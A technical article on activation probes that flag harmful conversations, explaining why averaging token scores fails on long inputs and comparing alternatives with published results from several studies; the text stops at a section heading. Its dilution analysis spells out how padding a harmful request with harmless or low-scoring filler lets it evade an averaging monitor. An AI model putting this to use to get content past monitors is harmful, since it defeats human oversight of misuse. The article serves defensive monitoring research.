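# Pooling token scores in harm-detection probes: why averaging fails on long conversations, and the alternatives

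## What a probe reads and why its token scores must be combined

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input, rather than the model's input or output text. Developers train probes to detect a property of a conversation, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. The probe produces a score for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a long conversation yields thousands of scores, but the monitor must make a single decision about whether to flag the conversation. Pooling combines the scores into one number. The most common method is averaging, which does badly when a short harmful passage appears in a long, otherwise harmless text.

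### The case for probes

The main attraction of a probe is that it costs less than the obvious alternative, a second language model that reads and judges each conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe uses the internal states that the monitored model already computes to answer, and adds only a little arithmetic for each token.

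In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the compute needed for a probe and a separate classifier. Assuming 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that a probe on a single layer uses about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar accuracy. The ratio depends on what one compares, but all such figures apply only when somebody is already running the monitored model and has access to its internals.

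Two large developers have put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes Google DeepMind deployed with Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. The total overhead is roughly 1%.

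### From tokens to token scores

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In the models discussed here, the activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the activation at the word "it" can carry information about what "it" refers to. A probe reads these activations, so it can use context that a list of forbidden words would miss, though it can still behave like such a list. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for high-stakes conversations wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but didn't flag the same question without the word "emergency".

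The builder has to choose which layers to read. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to pick layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and Kramár and colleagues also use a single layer from the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead joins the activations of all layers into one very long vector, and its probe performed worse with fewer layers. Both approaches produce one vector per token, so the pooling problem is the same.

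A linear probe turns the vector x of one token into a token score:

s = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. For example, if each token had two numbers instead of thousands, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a token with x = (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A positive score suggests harm. Most builders then apply the sigmoid function, which converts any score to a value between 0 and 1 (1.5 becomes about 0.82). Training adjusts w and b to bring this value close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones.

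A training example for a probe is usually a whole conversation with a single label. Kramár and colleagues train on sequences that each have one activation per token and one yes-or-no label, and the labels in *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise cover a user's input and the assistant's reply together. Labelling every token would be laborious, and it isn't obvious what the right labels would be, such as whether the word "then" should count as harmful in a set of instructions for making a weapon.

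A 5,000-token conversation has 5,000 scores and one label. The scores must be combined into a single score during training, for comparison with the label, and again in use, for comparison with the threshold for raising an alarm. The method of combining them can differ between training and use.

### Averaging activations and averaging scores

There are two ways to average. One can average the n activation vectors of a conversation and score the result, or score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe they give the same number:

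(1/n) Σ (w·xⱼ + b) = w·((1/n) Σ xⱼ) + b

The weights w are the same for every token, so they can move outside the sum, and the average of n copies of b is b. Both orders appear in the literature. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, score first and average afterwards, as does the mean probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). The mean probe in *When Do Model Internals Help* (2026) fits its classifier to vectors that are already pooled. (It also rescales each number in those vectors before fitting, which does no harm to the equality, because one can fold the rescaling into w and b.)

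A builder can therefore train on averaged vectors and then apply the same w and b to single tokens. Bajwa and Poesio use token scores to draw heat maps that show where in a text the probe responds. The *Cost-Effective* study changes the pooling rule after training. It trains its moving-average probe on averaged vectors, but in use the probe scores each token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest smoothed value.

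The equality holds for the scores that a given w and b produce, but different training procedures can yield different w and b. Copying the conversation's label onto each token and penalising each token's error separately will generally produce a different probe.

It also fails when a nonlinear step comes before the average. Suppose a small neural network replaces the linear formula, and one of its units outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if the input is lower. If four tokens give the unit inputs of 0, 0, 0 and 4, its outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 3, which average 0.75. If the inputs are averaged first, the unit receives 1 and outputs zero, so the signal from the fourth token is lost. Published baselines may use either version, so it is worth checking which one before reimplementing them. Kramár and colleagues describe their neural-network probe in words as a network applied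 to the pooled vector (or to a single token's vector), but their formula averages the network's outputs over tokens, which is a different probe.

The sigmoid is nonlinear too. Applying it to each token's score before averaging caps how much any one token can contribute. A score of 5 becomes 0.993, and a score of 20 becomes just under 1.

"Max pooling" can also mean two different things. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of corporate sustainability text, takes the largest value of each number in the vector across all tokens and combines these values into a composite vector. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score. With w = (1, 1), b = 0 and two tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), the highest token score is 1, but the composite vector (1, 1) scores 2.

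### Why averaging became a common default

The *Cost-Effective* study gives two reasons for using a mean probe: training needs only one vector per sequence, and every token position still contributes some signal. With 4,096 numbers per token, averaging reduces a 10,000-token conversation from about 41 million numbers to 4,096. Kramár and colleagues instead trained an attention probe, which needs the activations of every token, on inputs of up to a million tokens. The data no longer fitted into their accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short inputs.

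Averaging also has no settings to tune, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had to choose a window length and a softmax temperature for other rules. In their tests, the mean probe was the strongest when training examples were few, and it came close to the best with more data. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. If the evidence is spread out like that, averaging is a sensible way to combine it.

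Averaging gives tokens that carry no evidence the same weight as those that do. Bajwa and Poesio had this problem with short prompts. Chat models wrap each message in fixed formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example and were identical in the two classes. Bajwa and Poesio left these tokens out of the pool because they diluted the signal. A builder can remove formatting tokens this way, but can't remove the forty pages of harmless code that a user has pasted in around a harmful question.

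The other rules differ in which tokens they let count:

- Last token: use only the final token's score, since its activation can draw on everything before it. (The *Cost-Effective* study appends a question about harmfulness first, which costs some extra computation.)
- Maximum: take the highest token score.
- Windowed: average the scores within each run of, say, 16 or 40 consecutive tokens and take the highest average.
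- Attention: learn a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts, then take the weighted average. Softmax pooling is a relative that derives the weights from the scores themselves.
- Turn by turn: pool within each message or exchange and judge it separately.

### How to tell whether a probe is any good

A monitor flags a conversation when the pooled score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate (false positive rate, FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The miss rate (false negative rate, FNR) is the share of harmful conversations that it does not flag, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

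A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless conversations it was measured on. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe flagged about 1% of short everyday requests, but 11% of "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks.

The usual summary measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Bajwa and Poesio describe it more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between probes whose scores lie on different scales and doesn't require choosing a threshold.

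The figure is convenient, but it covers every possible false-alarm rate, including many at which nobody would run a monitor. A service with a million harmless conversations a day and a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its classifiers at a rate of 0.1%.

Here is how a good AUROC can mislead. Take 1,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones. The probe gives 950 of the harmless ones a score below 0.3, but the other 50 are hard negatives with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. Of the harmful conversations, 40 score 0.95 and 60 score 0.5. The top 40 beat every harmless conversation and the other 60 beat 95% of them, so

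AUROC = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe can wrongly flag only 10 harmless conversations. This keeps the threshold among the hard negatives' scores, above 0.5, so the probe misses all 60 harmful conversations that scored 0.5 and detects 40%. If all 100 harmful conversations had scored 0.5, AUROC would still be 0.95, but the probe would detect none of them at this false-alarm rate.

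Real probes show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, yet their best probe detects only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor they tried detected 55%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language-model monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a high false-alarm rate is tolerable when a flag only triggers further review.

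The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is thus closer to what a builder needs to know, but it depends on very few conversations. In a test set with 200 harmless conversations, two of them determine the threshold. The *Cost-Effective* study found measurements at any single false-alarm rate too noisy and instead uses log-space AUROC, which is the area under the same curve with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis, here from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas in ordinary AUROC everything below 1% takes up a hundredth of the axis. With the area rescaled so that a perfect probe gets 1, the example probe's score falls from 0.97 to about 0.49. The two scores aren't directly comparable, however, because random guessing gets 0.5 on ordinary AUROC and about 0.02 on the log-space version.

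## How averaging hides a short harmful passage

### The dilution formula

Suppose a conversation has n tokens and k of them belong to a harmful passage. Each harmful token scores a, and each of the others gets a lower score, b. The scores sum to ka + (n − k)b, and dividing by n gives

mean = b + (k/n)(a − b)

The mean starts at the harmless level b and rises towards a in proportion to the harmful share k/n. Dilution is the fall back towards b as that share shrinks. If the threshold t lies between b and a, the monitor flags the conversation only if

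k/n > (t − b)/(a − b)

An averaging monitor therefore flags a conversation only when the proportion of harmful text, rather than the amount, is high enough, and a user can lower that proportion by pasting in harmless text.

Take a conversation of 20 turns, where a turn is one message by the user or the assistant and each turn has 100 tokens. One turn is harmful and its tokens score +6. The other 1,900 tokens score −2, and the threshold is 0. Then

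mean = −2 + 0.05 × 8 = −1.6

and the monitor misses the harm. To catch it, the monitor would need a harmful share above 2/8, or 25%, which means more than 500 of the 2,000 tokens. If the same harmful turn sits in a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the mean is −1.96.

The harmful turn's 100 tokens add 600 to the sum and each harmless token subtracts 2, so 300 harmless tokens, perhaps half a page, are enough to cancel the turn's score and hide it.

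Higher scores on the harmful tokens hardly help. At a harmful share of 5%, those tokens would have to score above +38 to lift the mean above zero, and at 0.5%, above +398. If the builder applies the sigmoid to each token before averaging, no score is high enough at either share. Harmless tokens then score 0.12 and harmful ones can't exceed 1, so more than 43% of the tokens must be harmful for the mean to cross a threshold of 0.5.

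### Threshold failure

Lowering the threshold would solve this if every harmless conversation averaged exactly −2. A threshold of −1.98 would then catch the harmful conversation at both lengths with no false alarms, and AUROC would be 1. This is a threshold failure, in which harmful conversations still rank above harmless ones but the original threshold of 0 is too high for long texts.

This mistake is easy to make because builders often set thresholds on short texts. Kramár and colleagues chose a single threshold for each probe using only short validation prompts, then applied it to prompts of up to a million tokens.

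Scores can also cross a threshold for reasons unrelated to length. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning a model lowered a frozen probe's scores for both harmful and harmless replies. The two groups stayed separable, but the average harmful score fell below the fixed threshold of 0, and the probe stopped flagging harmful replies. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), moving only the threshold after fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713, where chance is 0.5, but many errors remained.

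### Ranking failure

Real harmless conversations don't all average −2. One about cooking might average −2.6 and one about network security −1.3. Suppose these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful turn raises a conversation's average by (k/n)(a − b), which is 0.4 at 2,000 tokens and 0.04 at 20,000. The gap between harmful and harmless conversations is therefore 0.8 standard deviations at the shorter length and 0.08 at the longer one.

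Lowering the threshold now also flags more harmless conversations. If the averages of both classes follow a normal distribution with this spread, then at 2,000 tokens a threshold of −1.6 catches half of the harmful conversations and flags 21% of the harmless ones. At 20,000 tokens, catching half requires a threshold of −1.96, which flags 47% of the harmless ones. The monitor then does little better than chance, and no other threshold would fix that, because the averages barely rank harmful conversations above harmless ones. The table shows the same harmful turn in conversations of different lengths.

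| Tokens | Harmful share | Mean with the harmful turn | Gap in spreads | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25% | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | −1.2 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 5% | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | −1.96 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 1% |

It may seem odd that the spread stays at 0.5, since averages over more items usually become steadier. The reason is that token scores vary in two ways. They fluctuate from token to token within a conversation, and whole conversations sit at different levels. If the token fluctuations are independent,

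variance of the mean = (spread between conversations)² + (spread between tokens)²/n

Only the second term shrinks with length. Let individual tokens vary around their conversation's own level with a standard deviation of 2. By 2,000 tokens, averaging has reduced this fluctuation to 0.045, and the total spread is 0.502. At 20,000 tokens it is 0.500. A longer conversation about network security is still about network security. (Scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be alike, so in practice the second term shrinks more slowly than the formula implies.)

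Without the differences between conversations, dilution would reduce the gap much less. The gap would be 8.9 spreads at 2,000 tokens and 2.8 at 20,000, and would fall to 0.8 only at 250,000. So when Cunningham and colleagues write that danger in a long input can be "drowned by noise", the most important noise is probably the variation among harmless conversations.

A builder can tell the two failures apart by computing AUROC on long conversations alone, but the result depends on which harmless conversations are used. Suppose a researcher hides harmful requests in long documents and compares each document with the same document minus the request. In the example above, the harmful version scores 0.04 higher in every such comparison, even at 20,000 tokens, which makes the problem look like a pure threshold failure. But a deployed monitor has no clean copy and has to compare the document with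 other users' documents.

### How well the assumptions hold

In practice, the score of harmless text depends heavily on its subject, although the derivation uses the same score for all of it. At a single threshold, Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe flagged 0.5% of long harmless coding prompts but 8% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

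This lets an attacker hide more harmful text by choosing filler that scores lower. If pasted code scores −3 instead of −2, the harmful share needed to reach a threshold of 0 rises from 25% to 33%. With filler at −1, it would be only 14%. The 20-turn conversation with code as its filler averages −2.55, which is below an ordinary harmless chat at −2. Any single threshold low enough to flag that conversation would also flag the harmless chat, even if harmful code conversations rank above harmless code conversations.

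Scores also vary within the harmful passage. The formula stays exact if a and b stand for the average scores inside and outside the passage, but +6 is then a high estimate for a whole turn. Token heat maps in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) show high scores clustering on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. Suppose 20 of the turn's 100 tokens score +6 and the other 80, ordinary words such as "please", "then" and "of the", score −1. The turn then averages 0.4 and the conversation averages −1.88. The monitor would flag the conversation only if harmful turns made up more than 83% of its tokens.

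The most doubtful assumption is that the harmful passage doesn't change the other tokens' scores. This holds for tokens before the passage, since their activations can't depend on later text. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, note that a representation of the whole request can exist only from its last token onwards. Tokens after the passage, however, can draw on it and may score higher as a result.

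If m tokens follow the passage and each scores c higher because of it, the mean rises by a further (m/n)c. This increase can persist in long conversations because m can grow along with n. Suppose the harmful turn is the tenth of the 20, so 1,000 tokens follow it. Each of those tokens would have to rise by 3.2, from −2 to +1.2, to bring the mean up to 0, which is unlikely if they are small talk. A much smaller rise would help the ranking, since just 1 per token would widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.9. If the harmful turn comes last, there are no later tokens to raise the mean.

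The nearest evidence on how strongly later tokens carry such a trace comes from guardrails, which are language models built to classify text as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, embedded harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. In six guardrails, they measured how much attention the final token, where the model decides, gave to the harmful part. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew 128-fold, much less than the harmful part's weight in a plain average would fall. Even so, the share of harmful texts detected across 15 guardrails fell from 76% to 25%.

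The same experiment tests whether detection falls because the harmful share shrinks or because the input gets longer. When Chen and colleagues filled the extra space with copies of the harmful text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, but some comes from length itself, which the formula ignores. When they hid everything except the harmful part from the six guardrails, detection rose from 48% to 70%. Leaving only an equal amount of random filler visible lowered it to 24%, so shortening the input did not help by itself. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models had to pick out harmful sentences. The models found fewer of them as harmless sentences were added, even though the number of harmful ones stayed the same.

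Guardrails don't average token scores, so these results support the general idea of dilution more than the formula. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) come closer to testing the formula in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, which uses small networks to detect false statements in a model's answers from its activations. One version averages each learned feature over the tokens, and the other takes its maximum. If false statements occupy only part of an answer, averaging should fall further behind taking the maximum as answers get longer. In two of the three models tested, answers became about four times as long, and averaging's AUROC deficit grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points in one and from 2.8 to 4.6 in the other. In the third, answers only doubled in length and the deficit hardly changed (1.3 to 1.0 points). This fits the prediction, but the longer answers also came from different prompts with a different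 balance of true and false, and Fujikawa and Sato warn against attributing the changes to length alone.

### When the evidence is spread evenly

Suppose a user collects the parts of an attack plan over 20 turns by asking questions that are each only slightly suspicious. Every turn scores −0.5, while harmless conversations average −2, and no token stands out. A harmless text may well contain a higher-scoring token. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, a probe gave its highest scores in a harmless dessert recipe to the word "bomb".

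The mean works well on this conversation if the threshold is −1. The harmful share is effectively 100%, so the gap is the full 1.5, or 3 spreads, at any length. Under the same assumptions as before, the monitor catches 84% of such conversations and flags 2% of the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging helps because it removes the fluctuation from token to token and keeps the difference of 1.5. That difference is small compared with the fluctuation, so judging by one randomly chosen token would give an AUROC of only about 0.70.

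Evidence of this kind may be common for some properties, as McKenzie and colleagues suggested for high-stakes conversations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes models for signs that they have noticed an error in a prompt, includes averaging because deeper models may spread the signal over many token positions instead of concentrating it in the last one. Averaging is also steadier than using a single position. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), harmfulness readings from the last token were unstable over the course of a text, while the mean and maximum were stable.

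Lowering the threshold to −1 still misses the original example. The harmful share of tokens has to exceed 12.5%, so the monitor catches a 100-token harmful turn only in conversations shorter than 800 tokens. It misses a user who asks a single question scoring +6 and spends the other 19 turns on something else, even though it flags a user whose every message scores −0.5.

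## What tests on long inputs found

The most direct test of the dilution formula comes from Kramár and colleagues, who placed requests for help with cyberattacks inside prompts approaching a million tokens. Their averaging probe missed 99.13% of these requests, but only 13.69% of cyberattack requests in short prompts.

### The Gemini experiment

The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the user's input. Cyber misuse is hard for a monitor to detect because attackers' requests resemble those of people defending their own systems, and both resemble ordinary coding questions.

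Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. They left out long prompts because training on them takes much more compute. The validation data, which they used to set thresholds, contained only short everyday requests and short attacks. A probe could therefore work on long prompts only if what it learned from short ones carried over.

The researchers built long harmless prompts from coding requests in real user traffic. They used Gemini to recall several public code repositories related to each request, then pasted the code before or after the request until the prompt nearly filled the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the very start, at the very end or just before the last repository.

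A 100-token harmful request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. With the scores from the earlier example, +6 for harmful tokens and −2 for the rest, the request raises the average score by 0.0009.

Each type of probe was trained from 100 random starting points, and the version with the lowest validation error was kept. This selection mattered less than the probe's design. It lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average compared with a middling start, whereas the gap between the averaging probe and the best design was about 4 points.

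The threshold for each probe also came from the validation data. It minimised a weighted error in which false alarms on everyday requests count 50, misses count 5 and false alarms on hard negatives count 2. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so in practice the threshold minimised

(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate)/55

One extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much here as ten extra points of misses, because real attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than there are attacks to catch.

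### One kind of probe, two ways of scoring

The experiment is informative about pooling because it includes two linear probes that share a training method and differ in how they score a text. Both learn from averaged activations. The first also averages in use. The second applies the rule from Cunningham and colleagues, which keeps a running average e of the token scores s and takes its highest value:

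eⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½eⱼ₋₁

Each token's weight in the running average halves with every new token, so the latest four tokens carry 94% of the total weight however long the text is. If tokens have been scoring −2 and a harmful passage begins whose tokens score +6, the running average rises to 2, 4 and then 5 over the passage's first three tokens. A million tokens of code before or after the passage can't undo that rise, because the rule uses the highest value the running average reaches.

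| | Mean of all tokens | Highest running average |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| False alarms on short harmless coding requests | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% |

On the short prompts in the table, the two rules' miss rates differ by about two points. A builder who tested only on those prompts might reasonably choose the simpler rule.

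On long prompts, the averaging probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so a flag was very weak evidence of an attack. These rates come from a single threshold, so they can't show whether the threshold was badly set or the probe failed to rank attacks above harmless prompts. But a rise of 0.0009 in the average is very small, and the code differs from prompt to prompt because Gemini picked repositories to suit each request. The averages therefore probably reflect the code far more than the request, and if so, changing the threshold would not have fixed the probe.

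A probe with the same kind of training found more than 98% of the long attacks when it scored them differently, so the activations still contained the evidence and most of the loss happened in the pooling. Kramár and colleagues also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, and it missed 6.06% of the long attacks with 0.7% false alarms. But the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, so using a language model doesn't guarantee good results on long inputs.

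The running average's detections come with many false alarms. Out of 10,000 long harmless prompts, it would flag 1,355, compared with 50 for the mean. One short run of high scores is enough to trigger it, and such a run could occur at many points in 900,000 tokens of harmless code. Several other probes in the same study avoided this tradeoff, keeping both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate below 5% on long prompts without any long training data.

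The mean has a lower overall test error in the study than the running average, at 6.18% against 8.63%, but I would not read much into that order. Applying the stated weights once to each of the nine published error rates reverses it, giving about 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the running average. The published totals may count some categories more than once. A monitor whose traffic is mostly short and harmless can have a low overall error while missing nearly every attack in a long prompt, so the separate error rates are more informative.

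### The earlier comparison at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues had introduced the running average in 2025 because they expected the mean to do badly on long inputs. They tested probes for harm related to biological weapons on models of the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of them absent from training, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get a harmful answer from a model.

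The tests compared the probes with separate classifiers, each a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The running-average probe did better than the second smallest classifier (2%) but worse than the third smallest (9%). Since both probes were trained identically, the improvement came from the new scoring rule.

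The Gemini experiment leaves open whether a better threshold would fix the mean probe's weakness. This comparison helps answer that question because Cunningham and colleagues measured log-space AUROC, which doesn't depend on one threshold. The mean probe's weakness there was in ranking, so a better threshold would not have removed it. The researchers attribute the gap to dilution, but the measure covers the whole test set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

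Nobody had yet attacked these probes directly. The human attackers targeted Claude 3.5 models and didn't know about the probes or have access to them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Separating dilution from length

Harmful text can be more diluted in a million-token prompt than in a short one, but language models can also handle long texts badly for other reasons, such as the text exceeding the lengths they saw in training. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of dilution and length in their *LongGuard* tests of guardrails by comparing Wikipedia filler with repeated copies of the harmful text.

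The harmful and harmless samples came from 17 safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues inserted each one into Wikipedia text at the start, the end or one of three points in between. They had first discarded every chunk of Wikipedia that any of several guardrails flagged as unsafe, so that the filler would not trigger detections.

As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, detection fell by 51 points with Wikipedia filler and by 18 when the harmful text was repeated instead. If the 18-point loss is due to length, dilution accounts for the other 33 points, or about two-thirds of the total. This split is rough because repetition also puts harmful text at every position, so a guardrail that processes some parts of a long input poorly can still detect the harm elsewhere. The 18 points would then understate the effect of length.

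The guardrails also detected less when the harmful sample made up a smaller share of the padded text. For user prompts, they detected 73.7% of the texts in which the harmful sample made up at least half of the words and 31.7% of those in which it made up less than 0.5%. For model replies, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%.

The share of harmless samples that the guardrails correctly passed as safe fell by only 1.3 points on average. So on long inputs they drifted towards classifying everything as safe, as a probe does when averaging dilutes the scores of harmful tokens, rather than simply becoming erratic.

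The size of the loss varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an OpenAI model, still detected 69% of harmful texts at the greatest length, down from 84%. WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to 0.09%, but that drop overstates how often it failed to recognize harm, because around 40% of its outputs at that length didn't follow the required format and Chen and colleagues counted all of those as wrong.

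### Dilution inside the model

Dilution affects these guardrails even though none of them averages token scores. Chen and colleagues propose that the cause is attention, the operation by which a language model brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Attention takes a weighted average of that information. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so more weight on filler leaves less for the harmful passage.

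Suppose each of k harmful tokens gets r times as much weight as each of the other n − k tokens. The harmful passage then receives a total weight of

kr/(kr + n − k)

With r = 1, this is k/n, the plain average. With r = 20 and 100 harmful tokens, the harmful passage gets 87% of the weight in a text of 400 tokens and 9% in a text of 20,000. Its weight falls by a factor of about 10, while its share of the text falls by a factor of 50. Giving harmful tokens more weight slows the dilution but can't stop it unless r keeps growing with the length of the text.

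The final token's attention to the harmful part fell much more slowly than the harmful share of the input did. When Chen and colleagues filled the rest of the input with copies of the harmful text, that attention didn't fall. The models' preference for the answer "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with the attention, and detection fell with it. After adjustment for length, attention still correlated with this preference at 0.65, and the preference correlated with detection at 0.83.

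These correlations could still have a common cause, so the researchers also picked out the attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer) that focused most on harmful text and multiplied the weight those heads gave it by 2, 4 and 8. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads lowered detection slightly. Attention in these heads therefore affects the verdict, but the largest gain recovers only a small part of the 51-point loss. Cutting the input into short pieces and judging each separately recovers much more.

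A probe that reads only the last token depends on what attention has carried there, so it can suffer from dilution even though it averages nothing. Learned pooling weights are subject to the same dilution, and the basic attention probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 88% of the long attacks. A probe that scores every token can also use the activations at the harmful passage. The running average's miss rate of 1.73% suggests that those activations stay readable even when the request comes at the end of a prompt full of code.

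### Hallucinations and reasoning traces

Two tests on other tasks could show whether the problem is general, but both are weaker evidence than they first appear.

In Fujikawa and Sato's hallucination study, maximum pooling's lead over the mean grew with answer length on two of three models. The lead grew most on Mistral-Nemo, although both methods improved there. When the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the mean's AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.728 and the maximum's from 0.750 to 0.849. The mean's AUROC fell only on the largest model, from 0.753 to 0.742.

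Maximum pooling also beat the mean on short answers, in all twelve combinations of four question-answering benchmarks and three models. Its average lead on each benchmark was between 1.5 and 2.1 points. Average answer lengths ranged from 6 to 35 tokens, so averaging would dilute a high token score much less than in an answer of several hundred tokens. Some of the lead may therefore have a cause other than dilution. The Mistral-Nemo result is also probably noisy, because only 69 of the long training answers contained hallucinations.

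The maximum's lead over the mean also depended on what the maximum was taken over. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations instead of the learned features, it did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve short-answer combinations.

The second test used reasoning traces, the long text that some models write to work through a problem before they answer. The probes in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* use the prompt and the trace to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. An earlier version of the paper reported that average pooling performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.64 across models and training sets, while maximum pooling reached 0.84 to 0.97. It attributed the poor results of averaging to dilution by the many neutral tokens in a trace.

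The revised AUROCs are very different, at 0.913 for average pooling, 0.925 for maximum pooling and 0.720 for the last token. The original value of 0.32 was already a reason for doubt. It means that a harmful item scored below a harmless one about two times in three, but dilution alone only makes harmful texts look like harmless ones, which pushes AUROC towards 0.5. The revised gap between average and maximum pooling, 1.2 points, is the one to cite as evidence that averaging fails on long reasoning.

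### Where averaging did best

McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking to that of the Gemini experiment. They compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, using probes trained on synthetic examples and tested on existing collections of chats, tool-use dialogues and medical text. Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with similar results. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The maximum and the highest 40-token window average were weaker than the leading three, except on one medical collection, where they did almost as well.

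The likely reason is that the stakes depend on the whole conversation. In an average, the rest of the text can offset the single most alarming word, which alone determines the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may be enough to determine the stakes in the medical collection, which would explain why the maximum did well there.

Their test texts were also unlikely to show dilution, because each label describes a whole text and nobody had padded the texts with unrelated material. Evidence in such texts is spread evenly, which suits the mean. The ranking is good evidence for properties of a whole text, but I doubt it helps a builder much with detecting a single harmful request in a long document.

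One of their own handwritten examples suggests the opposite. They asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street, and report that embedding a high-stakes request this way can lower their attention probe's score. The example is only one sentence long.

Averaging also has some support from outside harm detection. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* compares ways of summarising a model's activations in vision-language, reasoning and protein tasks. The mean over generated tokens matched independent reference representations better than any single token did. This result counts against last-token probes more than against maximum or windowed pooling. Averaging also showed no such benefit for prompt tokens, which the probes in the Gemini and Anthropic experiments read.

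These results fit together if one considers how much of the text is needed to decide the label. An averaging probe may miss the harm in a conversation that would still count as harmful with 95% of it deleted. If the label would be impossible to decide after that cut, the deleted text was evidence and the average should include it.

### Padded prompts and real conversations

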